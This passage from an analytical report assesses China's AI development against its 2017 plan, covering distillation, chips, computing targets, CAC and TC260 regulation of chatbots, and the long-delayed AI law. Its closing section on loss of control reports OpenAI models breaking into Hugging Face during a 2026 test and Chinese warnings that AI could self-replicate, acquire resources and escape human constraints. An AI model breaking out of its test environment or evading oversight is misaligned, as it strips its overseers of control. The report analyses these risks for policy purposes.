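Chinese companies have a stronger position in cheap models that developers can download and adapt. In the 30 days to 7 October, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, processing about 85 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). OpenRouter's figures show demand from developers who compare prices, but don't cover people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

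American officials link China's progress to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*). An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap with China had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

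The disagreement matters for the 2030 goal because a company that relies mainly on distillation needs someone else to build the stronger model first, so it can follow closely but will struggle to lead. GRPO is evidence that Chinese developers do more than copy, but it doesn't show how much of their progress came from the outputs of American models.

### Chips, computing power and people

Chips remain China's clearest weakness, as they were in 2017. VandeHei describes Nvidia's products as far better than anything China makes, including Huawei's. US-led restrictions keep the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Domestic AI chips passed a 50 per cent share in Chinese data centres in late 2024, according to TrendForce figures in Global Times' *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025). This share measures independence from foreign suppliers,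 and export controls can raise it even if the chips don't improve.

CAICT found that some domestic chips ran DeepSeek's R1 about as accurately as foreign systems. This is a modest achievement, because a model should give much the same answers on any chip that runs it correctly. Speed, cost and the ability to train new models are harder tests. The government evidently also considers the problem unsolved, since its new plan for electronics manufacturing makes "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" the top priority (Global Times, *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan*, 2026).

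The largest computing clusters are American. CAICT's January 2026 report describes one at Elon Musk's company xAI with 230,000 Nvidia chips and a second under construction with 550,000 in its first phase. In early 2025, Xinmin Weekly celebrated China's first home-built cluster of 10,000 chips. CAICT expects electricity supply to limit the growth of such clusters, and China has an advantage there. BloombergNEF, cited by VandeHei, expects China to add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years.

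China's most impressive research figure is its 60 per cent share of the world's AI patents, which the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies reported in November 2025. But patent counts reveal little about quality, and ABC News reports that the United States has led for years in research and citations. Evidence on talent is weaker still. Wang Yiming, a former deputy director of a State Council research centre, said in April 2026 that China produces as many engineering graduates a year as all developed countries combined. That doesn't show whether China still has the shortage of top AI researchers it had in 2017.

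### The 2017 research agenda and large language models

Most of the recent progress came from large language models, which did not exist in their present form when the State Council chose its research priorities. Some of those priorities remain relevant. Cross-media intelligence resembles today's models that handle text, images and sound together, and work on autonomous systems continues in robots and self-driving cars. Swarm intelligence and brain-inspired computing contributed much less to this progress. CAICT's account of model development in 2025 centres on the Transformer, the standard design for language models, and on reinforcement learning.

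State research funding followed the older list. The science ministry's final call for projects for 2020 covered all five of the plan's main directions, and the draft call had included a topic on spiking neural networks, which imitate the electrical pulses of nerve cells. The ministry offered about 560 million yuan for 22 tasks, an average of about 25 million each. Applicants for the applied tasks had to raise at least twice the ministry's funding from other sources.

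Companies bet more heavily on language models than the government did. China Daily names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai as the leading Chinese challengers. Of these, only Alibaba was among the ministry's 15 platform companies, and the ministry had assigned it smart cities. This is evidence against the ministry's ability to pick technologies, but not necessarily against the plan, which had left technical choices to companies. The plan may also have helped these companies indirectly by training engineers and encouraging investment.

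### From industry size to adoption

In August 2025 the State Council launched AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy, government and daily life. It calls for deep integration of AI in six key areas by 2027. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) sets its 90 per cent target for the uptake of new AI devices, agents and similar applications. A city could reach that level with very little change in its factories, especially if ordinary phones qualify as AI devices. VandeHei's description of the 2030 goal as integrating AI "across 90% of the economy" is therefore probably too broad.

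AI also has a larger place in the national five-year plan for 2026–2030, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026—2030年）规划纲要* (2026). VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI, about five times as many as in the previous plan, and notes a full chapter on computing power. The industry ministry has set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of computing capacity for AI by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). One EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second.

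Computing capacity was 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025 (Xinhua, *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025*, 2026) and 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026 (Xinhua, *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading*, 2026). It would have to grow by about 40 per cent a year to meet the target, which is slower than its recent pace. The government can raise capacity, like industry size, by spending money, and the figure doesn't show how much of the capacity is used.

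Leadership of AI policy has moved away from the Ministry of Science and Technology, which ran the 2017 plan. The National Development and Reform Commission now speaks for AI Plus, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads on factories and computing. Eight agencies issued MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), and the science ministry was not one of them.

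Li Lecheng said just over 30 per cent of manufacturers with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Better models may not raise that share quickly. Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council institute, said in China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) that the main obstacles were strict requirements for data and reliability, varied production settings, and cost.

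## Laws, ethics and safety assessment, 2019 to 2026

The State Council wanted the first norms in some areas by 2020, an initial legal system and an ability to assess and control AI safety by 2025, and a more complete legal system by 2030. Most of the detail is in a late chapter of the plan on "guarantee measures". The State Council wanted a way to trace what an AI system had done and who was accountable for it, with clear rights and duties for everyone involved. Supervision would have two tiers, one for design and one for use, and would follow an algorithm from its design to its application. Officials would monitor risks and give early warnings. They would also develop test methods and indicators, build a test platform for use across many fields, and promote safety certification. Self-driving vehicles and service robots were to get safety rules first.

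The plan called for officials to assess *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. DigiChina translates it as "safe" in the general aim of "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, and as "security" in the 2025 target of "security assessment and control capabilities". An *anquan* assessment can test whether a chatbot insults the Communist Party or whether it can help someone build a weapon, and whether China met the 2025 target depends a lot on which kind of test counts.

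### 2020: principles without penalties

In June 2019 an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published the *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*. The eight principles include fairness, respect for privacy, shared responsibility and "agile governance", which means revising rules as the technology changes. They carry no penalties and are not binding on their own. The ministry's platform companies had to follow them, but breaking a principle was not in itself grounds for closing a platform.

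The regulations were also limited. From January 2020, rules on online audio and video required providers to label fabricated content made with deep learning. This was enough to meet the plan's very easy 2020 target, which called for regulations only in "some areas".

### 2025: binding rules from the internet regulator

The same committee published more specific *Ethical Norms* in September 2021, with six basic requirements and 18 further ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The norms were also voluntary.

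Most of the binding rules came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a history for the Carnegie Endowment, says the CAC had played only a marginal part in AI policy before 2020. The table includes one set of rules from outside the CAC, the ethics review measures, which the science ministry led.

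| In force from | Subject | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Register the algorithm; give users control over personalisation |
| January 2023 | Synthetic media, including deepfakes | Label generated content; check users' real identities |
| August 2023 | Generative AI | Assess safety and file with the regulator before offering certain public services |
| December 2023 | Ethics review of research | Set up a review committee for sensitive work; get a second expert review for the riskiest projects |
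| September 2025 | Labelling of AI-generated content | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata |

Some of these rules changed products. Singer and Sheehan note that platforms added a way to turn off algorithmic recommendations. Other provisions, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce. The registration system created by the 2022 rules mattered more, and the CAC later adapted it for generative AI.

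In September 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, followed by a second version a year later. The first version separates risks inherent in the technology, such as unreliable output, from risks in its use, such as fraud, and suggests measures against each. The framework is non-binding guidance.

By 2025 China had an "initial system of laws" for AI, but the AI-specific parts had low legal rank. Statutes passed by the legislature rank above State Council regulations, and both rank above the rules of individual ministries. The plan's phrase, 法律法规, strictly means statutes and State Council regulations, but everything in the table comes from ministries and agencies. Two statutes from 2021, on data security and personal information, cover parts of AI, and the personal information law has a clause on automated decisions.

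### How a company launches a chatbot

Suppose a company has trained its own language model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot. The tests below are from TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, as published in February 2024.

1. **Checking the data.** The company samples each source of training data and rejects any source with more than 5 per cent illegal or harmful material. People then check at least 4,000 items from the whole collection, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.
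2. **Testing the answers.** The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
3. **Testing refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should.
4. **Filing.** The company sends its safety assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the local office of the CAC. The national office makes the final decision.
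5. **Disclosure.** Once the chatbot is online, the company has to show the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page.

The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. A firm that builds its chatbot on another company's filed model only has to register with the local office.

Eight of the 31 risks fall under violations of "core socialist values". They include inciting subversion and damaging the country's image, but also terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine risks concern discrimination, five commercial misconduct, seven other people's rights, and two the accuracy and reliability of services in fields such as medicine. Each socialist-values or discrimination risk needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20. The socialist-values group must therefore have at least 400 questions, a fifth of the smallest permitted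 set.

The CAC probably gives political content more weight than that. Singer and Sheehan report that its specialist teams focused strongly on answers to politically sensitive questions when they audited models. A company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether, because the chatbot should answer some questions about China's political system and history.

The document gives dangerous capabilities very little attention by comparison. None of the 31 risks is specifically about biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from human control. Under the document's general provisions, developers are to be cautious about AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for the use of AI in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. The document has no required questions or pass mark for any of these concerns.

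Companies filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, for a total of 302. The total reached 988 by the end of June 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). It rose to 1,245 by 31 October, with another 955 applications or features registered locally, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The latest additions include three services that run on phones and one built for human-like companionship or conversation.

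Filings rose from about 20 a month in 2024 to about 66 a month in September and October 2026. Singer and Sheehan took the early part of this rise as a sign that the CAC was confident it could control models' output. The rise could also mean that more companies applied, or that they had learned how to pass. The number of rejected applications would help show which explanation is right, but the CAC's notice covers only successful ones.

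By 2025, China could assess and control chatbot content on a large scale. That met the target if *anquan* referred to this kind of content control. The target may instead have meant the ability to find and contain dangerous capabilities, and the filing system is weak evidence that China had that ability.

### The AI law that has not arrived

In June 2023 the State Council included a draft AI law in its 2023 legislative plan, for submission to the legislature's standing committee (Digital Policy Alert, *New AI law in State Council Legislative Work Plan for 2023*). The law was also in the 2024 plan, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), but the government published no draft. In May 2025 the law did not move up in priority, according to Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025). The State Council no longer promised a draft that year, though AI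 legislation stayed on the standing committee's list as a preliminary item.

The legislature added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the clause took effect in January 2026. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) describes the draft as supporting basic research, algorithms and infrastructure, along with better ethical standards, risk monitoring and safety regulation. The clause gives AI policy a basis in statute and commits the state to broad aims, but it adds no detailed duties for AI developers.

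Official interest in a full law returned in 2026. In its May plan, the State Council called for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, as Legal Daily reported in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). The standing committee was more cautious. It asked for research and drafting but set no date for considering a bill. In July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission promised to speed up work on the AI law, according to TMTPost (2026).

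On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the commission, repeated the promise. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that the government would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law and also write separate rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Safety standards would cover an AI system's whole life cycle. Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) adds that companies would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out products under supervision. They would also have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang's reported remarks include no date for a draft, and after three years of similar announcements, this one is modest evidence that a law is close.

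### One law or many

Supporters of a single AI law, including some delegates to the National People's Congress in 2025, want a common framework for a technology that now affects most of the economy, according to BABL AI's *China’s National People’s Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*. Scholars have written several drafts of such a law. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the first, which DigiChina published in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). A second, which CSET translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024), came from a law institute in Shanghai. In April 2024 a revised model law proposed a "negative list". Developers of AI on the list would need a licence, and other developers would only have to register.

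Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the same academy, argued for separate rules in the Legal Daily interview, which China Daily excerpted in *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). AI in a hospital and AI in a car carry different risks, and a law covering both may offer little useful guidance on either. Lawmakers can write separate rules quickly and later draw on court cases and local experiments for a general law. Zhi would delay the general law until lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how existing regulation works in practice. But AI keeps changing, so a government could use these conditions to wait indefinitely.

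Zhi's priorities are a good argument for the other side. They include moving algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment into higher-ranking law, to give them more authority, and dividing liability between developers, providers and users. The State Council had asked for clear responsibilities in 2017, and Zhi still listed them as a priority nine years later.

The two approaches are compatible if the law is short. Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed alongside Zhi, wanted it to focus on who makes which decisions and by what procedure. Ministries could then write the technical rules and change them without returning to the legislature. Wang's November statement points to the same combination, and a law of this kind would be the clearest way to meet the 2030 target of a more complete system.

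### Promotion and control

Singer and Sheehan attribute the timing of China's AI rules to its leaders' confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy. They describe a period of promotion and little regulation from 2017 to early 2020. The government then tightened control until late 2022, while growth was strong and Chinese firms led in face recognition. ChatGPT and a weak economy pushed it back towards promotion. Since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, confidence has been high, which favours control, but the economy has stayed weak, which favours promotion.

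In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed rules requiring developers of generative AI to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and outputs, which was practically impossible. Scholars objected publicly, and companies, especially Baidu, lobbied in private. The final version in July was milder, and its second signatory was the National Development and Reform Commission, whose main concern is economic growth.

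This only partly fits the theory. In April 2023 China was behind in technology and its economy was weak, yet the CAC first responded with a very strict draft. Singer and Sheehan's account explains the revision better than the draft. The draft looks more like the habit of an agency whose main job is controlling content. Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that their account also offers little guidance for the period since 2025. Wang's promise of both sandboxes and life-cycle safety standards would fit either looser or stricter regulation.

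### Did the 2017 plan cause the rules?

The plan led to the 2019 principles and the 2021 norms. The ministry implementing the plan set up the committee that wrote both documents, and their titles repeat the plan's phrase "new generation".

The case that the plan led to the binding rules is much weaker. Those rules came mostly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which had little role in the plan, and they responded to the later spread of personalised feeds, deepfakes and then ChatGPT. The State Council had also wanted to regulate self-driving vehicles and service robots first, but the CAC started with recommendation algorithms. An amendment to the national Road Traffic Safety Law was still on the State Council's agenda in 2026, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

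The plan may still have helped by establishing early that China would regulate AI as well as promote it. Officials who wanted to supervise algorithms could cite a State Council document. But a government this concerned about online information would very probably have regulated feeds and chatbots without it, so the plan's drafters deserve credit more for anticipating the binding rules than for influencing them.

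### Loss of control

The 2017 plan covers extreme risks only briefly. It lists "robot alienation" among the problems that countries should study together but does not define the term, which probably refers to robots that act against human purposes. TC260's 2024 framework is more explicit and does not rule out that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee also called for a system to supervise AI safety. Singer and Sheehan report that Xi Jinping later told a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks.

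The tone sharpened in 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. Zhong Yan (2026) discussed the break-in in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, an article on the website of *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal. Zhong quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who considers such fears exaggerated. Zhong sided with those who see a real risk, but also blamed America's market-led approach for the incident.

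In November the journal itself published a stronger warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. TC260 had described something similar two years earlier, in an official but less authoritative publication. The editors kept the passage in a shorter version for the journal's website eleven days later.

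The essay's remedies are much milder than its warning. Qing wanted AI to remain under human control at all times, with firm safety limits, monitoring and emergency response. But the essay doesn't propose a pause or compulsory tests for frontier models. It recommends that countries start cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and it criticises export controls and exclusive groups of countries. It is probably both a serious warning about AI and an argument for China's preferred diplomacy.

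China has people who can test for these dangers. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer and Sheehan find its claim of strong government support credible. Sixteen Chinese companies had announced safety commitments a few weeks before the launch. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published tests of leading models for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication.

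The main weakness is that the association appears to have no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, but its filing rules apply to public services and exempt models that companies only develop or use internally. A model could therefore become dangerous in a laboratory, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, without its developer having to file anything. The disclosure duty Wang described would narrow this gap if it covered internal models, but regulators would still learn only about dangers companies had looked for and found.
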